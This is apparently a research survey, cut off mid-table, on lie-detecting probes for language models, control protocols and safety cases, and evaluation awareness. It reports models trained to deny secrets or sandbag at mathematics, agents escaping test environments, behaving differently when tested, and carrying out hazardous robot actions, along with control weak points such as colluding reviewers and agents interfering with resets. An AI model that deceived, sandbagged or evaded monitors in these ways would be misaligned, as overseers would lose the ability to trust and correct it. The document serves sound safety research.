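Developers may have no confirmed lies to train a probe on, only honest answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show what goes wrong in that case. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the model should give | Used to train the probe |
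|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

With an ally, the secret bit and the expected answer are always the same, so training a probe to predict either one uses the same labels and produces the same probe. More conversations with allies would not show which one the probe reads, even if it scored perfectly on them. Jayabahu calls this ambiguity *perfect aliasing*. With a rival, the bit and the answer are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the bit is a, its AUROC for the answer must be 1 − a.

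In the main experiment, Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it got the bit almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still encoded the bit. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

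A probe trained on honest answers does not always fail in this way. In a second experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Validation on honest answers did not reveal this difference.

The remedy of training on both kinds of conversation requires labelled lies, which developers don't have if they have not yet caught a model lying. The better probe in the main experiment also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt. When models had to work out the bit from a comparison, a probe could still read it in deeper layers, but none of those models lied reliably. Even if a probe can read the bit, the model may not use it. Pushing the Gemma model's activations along the better probe's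 direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

The game is a small case of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, posed for much more powerful systems. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The model's internal state encodes the tampering, but the footage doesn't show it.

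Developers could train a second system, called a reporter, to answer questions about what happened, using cases that people can judge. The reporter might learn to translate the model's knowledge, or it might learn to predict what a person who saw the footage would say. Both kinds of reporter give the right answer whenever people do and differ only when the footage is misleading, so training cannot distinguish between them.

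The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposed remedy, rewarding reporters whose answers are more variable or depend more on the model's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the footage, then describes that situation. Its answers vary and depend on the internal state, but they don't report what the model knows.

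### Other features a probe can mistake for truth

Probes also pick up features that merely correlate with truth in their training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several that earlier researchers found, including negation, writing style and how probable the text is.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny facts, such as a flat-earther. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. With Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. However, all the false answers came after an instruction to play a character and all the true ones came after the ordinary instruction, so recognising the instruction was enough to score well. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character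 instruction, one probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

Tests that reverse the usual link between truth and some other feature were built to find out what the probes were tracking. In one, the model is told to answer a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round ones. For 7 + 6, the options are "(13)", which is true but disobedient, and "[11]", which is false but obedient. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on this test, and the exception tended to score falsehoods above truths elsewhere. The probes seem to have learned, at least in part, to detect disobedience.

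von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, which separates truth from obedience. It scored 1.000 on the reversed tests, as they expected, since they had designed its training data for them. Its 0.976 on characters is more informative. Even so, they expect to find more misleading features. With the newer Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed all the reversed tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction.

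A model's representations can also change within a single conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying prepared conversations to a model, including one in which it comes to call itself a god. Its representations of general facts stayed roughly the same, but those of questions about the conversation's subject could change dramatically. A probe's score would not show whether the model's beliefs had changed or only the way it encoded them.

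### Why good labels for deception are lacking

Researchers can separate truth from obedience only if they know which answers are lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical rule from the Liars' Bench dataset. The rule counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that such rules do not identify *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. It gives three reasons.

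Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A model that summarised loan applications is harder to classify. Its training rewarded favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

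Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. One test casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a possible security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as though it were writing a story. If it was, it may not have been deceiving anyone, just as a novelist isn't when a character lies. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers.

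Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Gemini may therefore have been sincere when it said "I am Qwen" after being told it was, but a researcher comparing that statement with its usual answer would label it a lie.

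The underlying difficulty is working out what a model believes from what it does. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. Researchers are much less sure what a language model wants, if anything. A model that only converses takes no actions besides making statements, so there is little independent evidence of which statements to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in human choices, but people can draw on shared assumptions about what other people want.

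### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labelling problem and think none is enough alone. One is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce and include most of the lies that matter. But a model can state a falsehood by reflex or as part of a story, and its beliefs can shift with the prompt.

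Researchers could label examples by the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If that reasoning includes a plan to deceive, the label is usually clear. However, if the model deceives without writing about it, this method labels the example as honest. A probe trained on such labels may learn to detect talk about deception rather than deception itself, and more capable models may be able to deceive without writing anything down.

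Researchers could train a belief into a model, for example with documents that describe a fictional world, and then train the model to deny it. They would still have to check that the model had acquired the belief, and the training to deny it makes that harder. Beliefs that affect other behaviour are the most promising, because researchers can look for those effects.

Researchers could study deception that arises without prompting, especially in agents, whose actions may contradict their words, but behaviour in realistic settings has many more possible explanations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that models might not yet deceive strategically in such settings. There are now more cases to study. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments and tried to mislead people. Labelling these cases still requires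 a view about what the agents believed and wanted.

The last option is to train the probe on simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic deception. It may well do so, but nobody can show that it does without confirmed cases to test it on. Developers would need such evidence before they paused a deployment because of a probe.

Even perfect labels would not guarantee a working probe, because lies might have nothing in common inside the network. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program doesn't have to represent the idea of a discovered attack, since it can find each one by searching through possible moves.

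### Testing lie detectors on models trained to lie

The largest test of whether detectors transfer from simple lies to trained ones comes from AISI. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors:

- The *Apollo probe*, named after the organisation that developed it, is a probe trained on instruction pairs.
- The *Did-You-Lie probe* reads the activations at the model's yes or no when someone asks whether it has just lied.
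- The *Unrelated Questions* classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie and uses the probabilities of the model's answers.
- A *judge*, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's answer and its chain of thought.

In the first part, Cooney and colleagues gave trivia questions to 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights. They used 64 instructions to be honest and 64 to lie, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral instruction. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. If this trend continued, detection would become easier as models improved.

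In the second part, they trained 13 model organisms to have a secret and deny it. One believes the user is a woman. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses the feminine form "allée". When asked whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then says it has no information. Other organisms invent citations or deliberately do badly at mathematics in English.

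Most of the detectors did far worse on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The median fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo probe, from 0.81 to 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for Unrelated Questions. The judge scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had discarded transcripts whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the secret belief. The remaining lies were ones that a reader of the reasoning could recognise.

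The probes retained some information. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. It failed partly because its alarm threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place.

To separate the effect of training from the type of lie, the researchers also put the instructions about the user's gender into an ordinary model's prompt instead of training them in. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions still scored close to chance, so they seem to fail on this type of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect.

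### What a 1% false alarm rate means

A simple coding error can also produce the wrong threshold. The Apollo probe's developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code did not match the described method. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by the average score of its tokens. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a role-play test from 96% to 73.2%.

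Even a detector with the original figures would produce mostly false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose a model lies once in 10,000 answers:

Real alarms: 1 × 0.732 ≈ 0.7

False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about 0.7% of the alarms are real. Even if the probe caught 96% of lies, just under 1% of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the corrected probe would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 13,700. But the probe can be useful if someone checks every alarm. It narrows 10,000 answers down to about 100 to check, with a 73% chance that the lie is among them.

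### Proving that a test model is lying

To measure how many lies a detector catches, researchers need cases where a model is certainly lying, so they must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. But a method that can show this is already a lie detector. Researchers can therefore test new detectors only on lies that some existing method can expose, at least in some setting, and this excludes the lies that would matter most, which no method exposes.

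Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven earlier families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many used Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable reports about itself. Before any special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. One set of supposed lies also depends on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of its questions may have a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

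They tried to improve on this by checking whether the secret beliefs showed up in behaviour outside the training data. The newer of their two base models acted on the belief about gender in 78% of such cases, and the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. This is good evidence that the beliefs were more than memorised replies, but it does not prove that a model held the belief while denying it.

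More recently, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts. In about half of them, a model says something false, usually by contradicting a fact established earlier in the conversation, so the label does not depend on what a particular model believes. They tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight and just over 80% on the two organisms with a belief about the user's gender. This is much better than the June results, although the labels again relied on the models' reasoning. A simpler method, which compares the probability of the model's admission with that of its denial, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

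The probe scored only 63% on the remaining organism, which underperforms at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right and the label wrong, because the model may not believe that it has the hidden goal when someone asks. The score rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the model's own bad mathematics. The explanation is plausible, but it uses one method of reading beliefs to correct another. If researchers could always excuse a probe's misses this way, no test could show that the probe had failed.

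Hollinsworth and colleagues built their own model organism, which recommends a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, with false alarms on 2% of honest answers. At the same false alarm rate, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The model may have no belief that it promotes the provider when it is talking to a free user, so an auditor who questioned it as a free user would learn almost nothing about its behaviour towards enterprise customers.

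### A weak hope and a strong hope

How much these problems matter depends on what developers want from a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues describe a *weak hope*, that lie detectors can be one useful tool among several, and a *strong hope*, that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. The weak hope only requires a probe to help people find problems, whether it detects lying or some other sign of misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible, and newer probes strengthen the case for it. Hollinsworth and colleagues told agents to carry out a secret side task and compared probes with another AI model that read the transcripts. With both set to a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than the other AI model did.

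The strong hope would allow a safety case to include a claim such as "there is at most a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a model's denial is a lie, and a probe with a 73.2% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate raises no alarm. The chance of a lie falls to

0.268 / (0.268 + 0.99) ≈ 21%

To bring it down to 5%, the probe would have to catch about 95% of such lies. Asking more questions would help only if the probe's mistakes were independent, but a probe that misses a lie because of how the model encodes it may miss it every time. The auditor would also need to know the detection rate for this model's lies, which brings back the circularity problem. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach of current methods. They trained none of their organisms to evade the detectors, so a model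 under pressure to hide its lies could be even harder to catch.

### Finding the truth without labels

*Unsupervised elicitation* tries to avoid the labelling problem by using no labels. One method writes two copies of a question asking whether a claim is true, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". It then looks for a direction in the model's activations along which the two copies get opposite, clearly separated scores. Truth should produce this pattern, because "yes" and "no" cannot both be right.

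Other features can produce it too. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, published by Anthropic, tested such methods under more realistic conditions, including techniques that train on easy labelled questions and are meant to generalise to hard ones. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, although the prompt was about truth.

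They also varied the balance of the data, because a developer looking for rare sabotage may have few or no examples of it. The unsupervised methods were poor at separating safe from malicious computer commands when the training data contained equal numbers of each, and they often became worse when almost all the examples were safe. In a third test, the researchers mixed mathematical solutions with opinions on political questions that have no agreed answer. The methods were often as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, and one classified every liberal answer as correct.

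Canavan and colleagues tried combining several probes, and combining unlabelled data with easy labelled examples. Both sometimes helped, but no technique worked reliably on all three problems. The tests used fairly small models and some artificial datasets, so better results may be possible. A more basic problem is that developers would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against, so a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

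### Which of these conditions can be checked

Whether a model has a belief is arguable. Smith and colleagues say it does to the extent that assuming it has the belief helps us predict its behaviour. Philosophers who think a belief needs an explicit internal representation would set a different standard. On the first view, experiments can provide evidence of belief. A model that uses the feminine "allée" in one conversation and gives health advice for women in another behaves as if it believed the user is a woman, though people can still argue about whether it holds that belief when it denies doing so.

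Researchers with labelled examples can directly check whether a model's activations encode a property. A probe's high score on new examples shows that the information is present if the test rules out other features that could explain the score. The information can also be present when a probe scores poorly, as Jayabahu's probes demonstrate.

How well researchers can check a label depends on the kind of lie. If a model contradicts a fact in its own transcript, a reader can check the label against the transcript. If a model has a hidden goal, researchers can test the label indirectly by looking for the belief in the model's reasoning or its behaviour elsewhere. If a model lies strategically and never reveals the belief in any setting, researchers can't check the label with current methods.

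Researchers can test indirectly whether the encoding stays the same. They can try a probe on kinds of lie that were not in its training data, reverse the features that usually accompany truth, or train model organisms to evade the probe. They must then argue that lies learned in ordinary training look the same inside the network as the lies constructed for these tests. They cannot yet check this for a capable model that has learned to deceive and has never been caught, because they have no known example to compare.

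## Control protocols: whether the worst case has been bounded

Developers who cannot tell whether a model is deceiving them can assume that it is and assess how much harm it could do. Control protocols are based on this reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes control as Google DeepMind's fallback in case training fails to give a model the intended goals. Under this approach, developers treat the model like an untrusted employee with access to the company's systems.

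### Assuming the worst about the model

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. A control argument starts from the assumption that a model has that ability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example with three claims: the system could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it, nobody will modify the system so that it can cause that harm, and nobody will steal its weights. A thief could run the model without the restrictions, so the argument would not cover the stolen copy. A control argument applies to a model in a particular setting, so it has to be made again when the setting changes.

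In return, developers no longer need to know the model's beliefs or goals. The argument still holds if the model learned the wrong thing from a reward model or a probe gave a false reading, provided that the safeguards don't rely on either one.

Assuming the worst also suits risks in which rare failures cause most of the harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that average performance is the wrong measure for such risks. Suppose one system loses £10 on each of a million tasks, while another loses £10 million on a single task and nothing on the rest. Their average losses are equal, but a random test of 3,000 tasks has a 99.7% chance of finding nothing wrong with the second system. If that system is hostile and can choose when to fail, the chance of detection is even lower, because it may never fail during a test.

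### What the argument needs in exchange

Researchers rarely have a confirmed hostile model to test a protocol on, so they use a red team instead. The team either controls the model directly or trains or instructs it to attempt a harmless stand-in for the real harm, and the testers record how far it gets. They conclude that the real model could do no worse, which follows only if the adversary in the test is at least as capable as the real model.

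Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team unrealistic advantages, so that it is stronger than any adversary the developers expect to meet. A failed attack is then better evidence of safety. But they also warn that such tests are better at finding weaknesses than at guaranteeing safety, because a method that nobody tried might have worked. In their example from image recognition, numerous papers at a 2018 conference proposed defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and relied on variants of the same effect. Within months, another team had designed better attacks that completely defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the seventh. The defences had seemed stronger at first because they had been tested against weaker attacks.

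A control argument also depends on some components being trustworthy, including software, people and often a second AI model that reviews the first one's work. If the reviewing model is misaligned too, it may withhold what it finds. Shah and colleagues suggest using weaker models that developers have reason to trust, or taking specific measures against collusion. But a weaker reviewer is more likely to miss something that a much more capable model has done.

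Control protocols also treat human overseers as trusted components. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports objections to the comparison between overseeing AI systems and overseeing employees, because AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, their failures are more likely to coincide, and they may produce more work than people can realistically check. Overseers also tire of alarms and defer to automated systems.

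Finally, the list of unacceptable outcomes must be complete, because limiting the listed harms does not limit the others. Shah and colleagues consider only catastrophic outcomes, and still find these challenging to define. The external reviewers found that DeepMind's framework covered misuse, misalignment and the automation of AI research, but not combinations, such as a scheming model helped by a malicious user. They also described ways a model could do no direct damage but leave the company's defences weaker for its successor to exploit, which a test that counts only immediate damage would miss. Defences could weaken without any scheming if staff came to depend too much on AI.

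Some published lists of threats are openly incomplete. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes the report's list as not exhaustive. An argument based on an incomplete list can still be useful, but its conclusion covers only the threats listed.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

All three conditions matter less where no single action can do much harm. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a setting low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". More precisely, suppose one decision can cause a loss of at most L, and the system makes k decisions before retraining can respond to the first. The setting is low-stakes if L × k is small compared with everything at stake.

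Suppose that an AI agent approves refunds of up to £200 for a retailer with an annual profit of £50 million, and that the developers retrain it after every 100 decisions. The most it can lose before retraining is £20,000, or 0.04% of the profit. If the same agent approved payments to suppliers of up to £20 million each, 100 bad decisions could cost £2 billion. Retraining after every payment would still leave £20 million at risk, or 40% of the profit. Faster retraining cannot reduce k, the number of decisions between retrainings, below 1, so a setting is high-stakes whenever one decision can do great harm.

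Christiano measures L as if the system behaved well after the decision, so L includes the decision's lasting effects. If one decision could disable the retraining or take control away from people, L would be enormous, even if the decision looked harmless at the time.

In a low-stakes setting, developers don't have to foresee every situation that the system will meet. It may do badly when conditions change, but it does little damage before retraining corrects it. Christiano's goal is that over T decisions, the total shortfall compared with an aligned system should be at most on the order of

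L × k × √T

Ignoring constant factors, the limit for the refund agent is £20 million over a million decisions, out of a worst possible loss of £200 million. Over 100 million decisions it is £200 million out of £20 billion, so the share falls from 10% to 1%. Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for simpler learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but has no proof.

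The formula also assumes that training can recognise every bad decision. Buhl and colleagues drop this assumption in their debate safety case, and add a term for errors that training never removes:

L × error rate × T

If the refund agent makes such errors in 0.1% of decisions, they could cost £200,000 over the first million decisions and £20 million over 100 million. The loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions, however often the developers retrain the agent.

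Low stakes therefore do not guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world in which every large change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. If people in that world cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can still deteriorate gradually, because nobody recognises the steps that training should correct.

### The fourth claim of the debate safety case

Three of the four claims in Buhl and colleagues' sketch concern how often their research agent gives wrong answers. The fourth is that the remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. Developers don't know which errors the judges will miss or what those errors would lead to, so Buhl and colleagues treat each one as if a capable adversary had chosen it to do the most harm. They say this gives their argument a "control" flavour. They mention that one could instead argue that the judges would catch the most serious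 errors, but that would add another condition about the judges.

The sketch begins with a list of outcomes. The agent works in an offline data centre, so it can affect the world only by escaping or through what people take out, which is either a research paper or something harmful that comes with it. This gives three threats: false research, malicious code and escape. The sketch includes a side-claim that there are no others, which it supports with threat modelling (working out how harm could come about) and advice from experts. It works through only the first threat.

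Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that would sabotage the research. The developers reset the data centre after each run, and they must show that the agent cannot take Z bad actions within one run.

Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and Z is 30. The average run has ten errors. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about 1 in 4 million. But a hostile agent has no reason to spread its errors at random. If the 0.1% is only an average over many runs, up to a third of the runs could contain 30 errors each, with none in the others. The error rate therefore has to stay within the limit in every run, and the sketch relies on continued training during the run to keep it there.

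Errors must not add up across runs either, since three ordinary runs together have 30 errors. Resetting the data centre should prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying system.

Z is harder to defend than the arithmetic. It comes from threat modelling, and it may fall as continued training makes the agent more capable. If Z were 12 instead of 30, the chance of reaching it would be about 30% even if errors were independent. The error rate also excludes misleading statements that are technically true, although a long series of them could do the same damage.

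The sketch also covers only part of the system. A second copy of the model, which cannot run code, advises the researchers. It could do harm by persuading them or giving misleading advice, so it needs a separate safety case. Developers must also show that the two copies together pose no extra risk.

All of this assumes that the developers keep to the plan, and Buhl and colleagues suggest that outsiders should regularly verify that they do. When UK AISI posted the sketch on a forum, one commenter expected the AI systems to subvert the set-up, perhaps by convincing someone to let them out, and thought this made the setting high-stakes. A member of the team agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch and that the sketch had not emphasised this possibility enough. The team member was more optimistic that control measures could deal with such problems for a while, and that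 debate would help to catch subtler sabotage during that time.

### When a few errors can do great harm

In a high-stakes setting, Z may be 1. A run with ten errors on average is then almost certain to contain a disastrous one. To keep the chance of disaster below 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in a million actions, a thousand times lower than before. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million independent trials without an error, by the rule of three.

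Retraining no longer helps, because the first error has already done the harm. The sketch's third claim, that the error rate stays low in use, fails along with the fourth. Developers would need to know in advance that the model will behave the same way once its actions have real consequences.

Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings, and they have some early ideas for extending the argument. One is to have the agent propose many actions and to assess them before it takes any. Another is that judges may make fewer mistakes where mistakes matter more, so the remaining errors are minor. This may be true, but relying on it means giving up the assumption that an adversary chose the errors.

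A setting can be high-stakes even if only the developer's own staff use the model. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether "internal deployment" included all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. A model that is low-stakes in a small research team might be high-stakes with access to one of those products. Anthropic's August report treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as a separate threat. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the report.

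### What engineers can argue and what substitutes can show

Security engineers are well placed to argue about what a setting allows an agent to do. They can trace which systems the agent can reach, estimate the most damage one action could do, and measure how many actions it takes before anyone can correct it. They can also argue that a list of possible outcomes is complete, though finding one missing outcome would refute that claim, and a search that finds none would not prove it.

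Outsiders can join this argument only if they know the details. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage. METR gave the company a checklist to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers, so its readers could not examine them.

Developers can test trusted components indirectly by planting faults, much as they would test a grader. If the reviewer is an AI, they must then argue that it would be as honest about a real attack as about a planted fault. Control was supposed to let developers avoid this kind of question about the main model.

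Substitute adversaries also provide an indirect test, but the hardest condition to check is whether the real model is more capable than the substitute. The gap may already be large for some models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. A protocol that withstands a public model may therefore fail against one of these, and a protocol that withstands a human red team may fail against any model that surpasses the team at the relevant skills. Buhl and colleagues avoid the most extreme cases by assuming that their agent is not extremely superhuman.

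Developers could instead have the real model play the adversary. The adversary would then have exactly the right abilities, but the test would be informative only if the model tried as hard to defeat the safeguards when testers asked it to as it would for its own purposes.

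## Evaluations: whether a model behaves in tests as it does in use

A control test in which the real model plays the attacker is informative only if the model tries its hardest. A *test of ability*, which measures what a model can do, such as whether it could plan a cyberattack, also depends on this. Developers who conclude from a low score that a model lacks an ability assume that the best performance they obtained is close to the best the model can do. A *test of conduct* measures what a model tends to do, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests, and is accurate only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use.

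The same response can mean different things in the two kinds of test. A refusal to write malicious code is a good result in a test of conduct, but in a test of ability it does not show whether the model could have written the code.

### How well models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and may mention it without acting differently. Tests of behaviour give misleading results when recognition changes how the model acts, but recognition is easier to measure than that change.

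In *EvalDetectBench*, a joint project of LASR Labs and UK AISI, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use of chatbots and coding agents. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the interaction came from a test suite or from live use, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. The AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

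Some of this reflects which model wrote the transcripts. In one experiment, all the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and differences between the writing models explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. The real transcripts also came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's private traffic. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. That holds only if models answer the question honestly, which nobody has tested.

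Smaller open models do less well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) tested 37 of them on 500 chat transcripts. Twenty-four of the models beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added about 0.07.

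Much of this ability was recognition of a format. In a second dataset, where test questions and real requests each appear in both exam-style and casual wording, the best score was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. A model that reacts to the format will still behave differently in tests if tests look like exams and users' requests do not. But testers can change a format more easily than they can disguise a test's purpose.

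Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures related to evaluation awareness, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. This may help explain why *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) found a much clearer relationship between awareness and model size. That study measured awareness from the activations of 15 models instead of asking the models about transcripts. A single awareness score is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a test.

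### What developers report

Developers publish a *system card* describing how they tested each major model. In the card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real situation.

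Later cards report more awareness of being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test much more often than earlier models did. The company added that this had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic also used tools that read the model's internal state. An AI judge scored each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

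cheema objects that the card estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Both matter to anyone relying on the audit. If the model becomes more careful when it recognises a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is in use. If it takes an artificial scenario less seriously, the audit makes it look worse.

### The same task in chat and in control of a robot

Tests can also mislead when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, because the setting differs from the one in which people will use it. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured the effect of setting by giving six models the same eleven tasks in six settings. Each task combines an ordinary instruction with a hazard. In one, someone asks a robot to light a candle whose wick is a few centimetres below a cotton curtain. The settings range from the simplest, in which the model answers a chat question about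 an imagined robot, to the most realistic, in which it controls a simulated robot arm one command at a time. The information that reveals the hazard is available in every setting. If the model declines, a scripted operator presses it up to three times, and the episode counts as unsafe if the model ever carries out the hazardous action.

The unsafe rate rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase, and the three closed models showed no measurable change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. It refused to light the candle in all ten chat episodes and lit it in all ten simulator episodes.

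In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting, so most of these failures occurred even though the model had noticed the hazard. Alt suggests that safety training covers conversations much better than it covers control loops. The simulator results come directly from the state of the simulated scene, but an AI judge scored the chat answers. Alt checked a sample of 50 verdicts by hand. Only three were "unsafe", and Alt disagreed with two of those. If the judge is generally too strict, the true difference between chat and simulator is larger than reported.

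SayDo also recorded whether the model's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 255 of its 660 episodes with a hazard. It acted unsafely in 62 of those, or 24%, and in 159 of the other 405, or 39%. This looks like a model that behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, but the settings complicate the comparison:

| Setting | Suspected a test | Acted unsafely |
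|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imagined robot | 61% | 2% |
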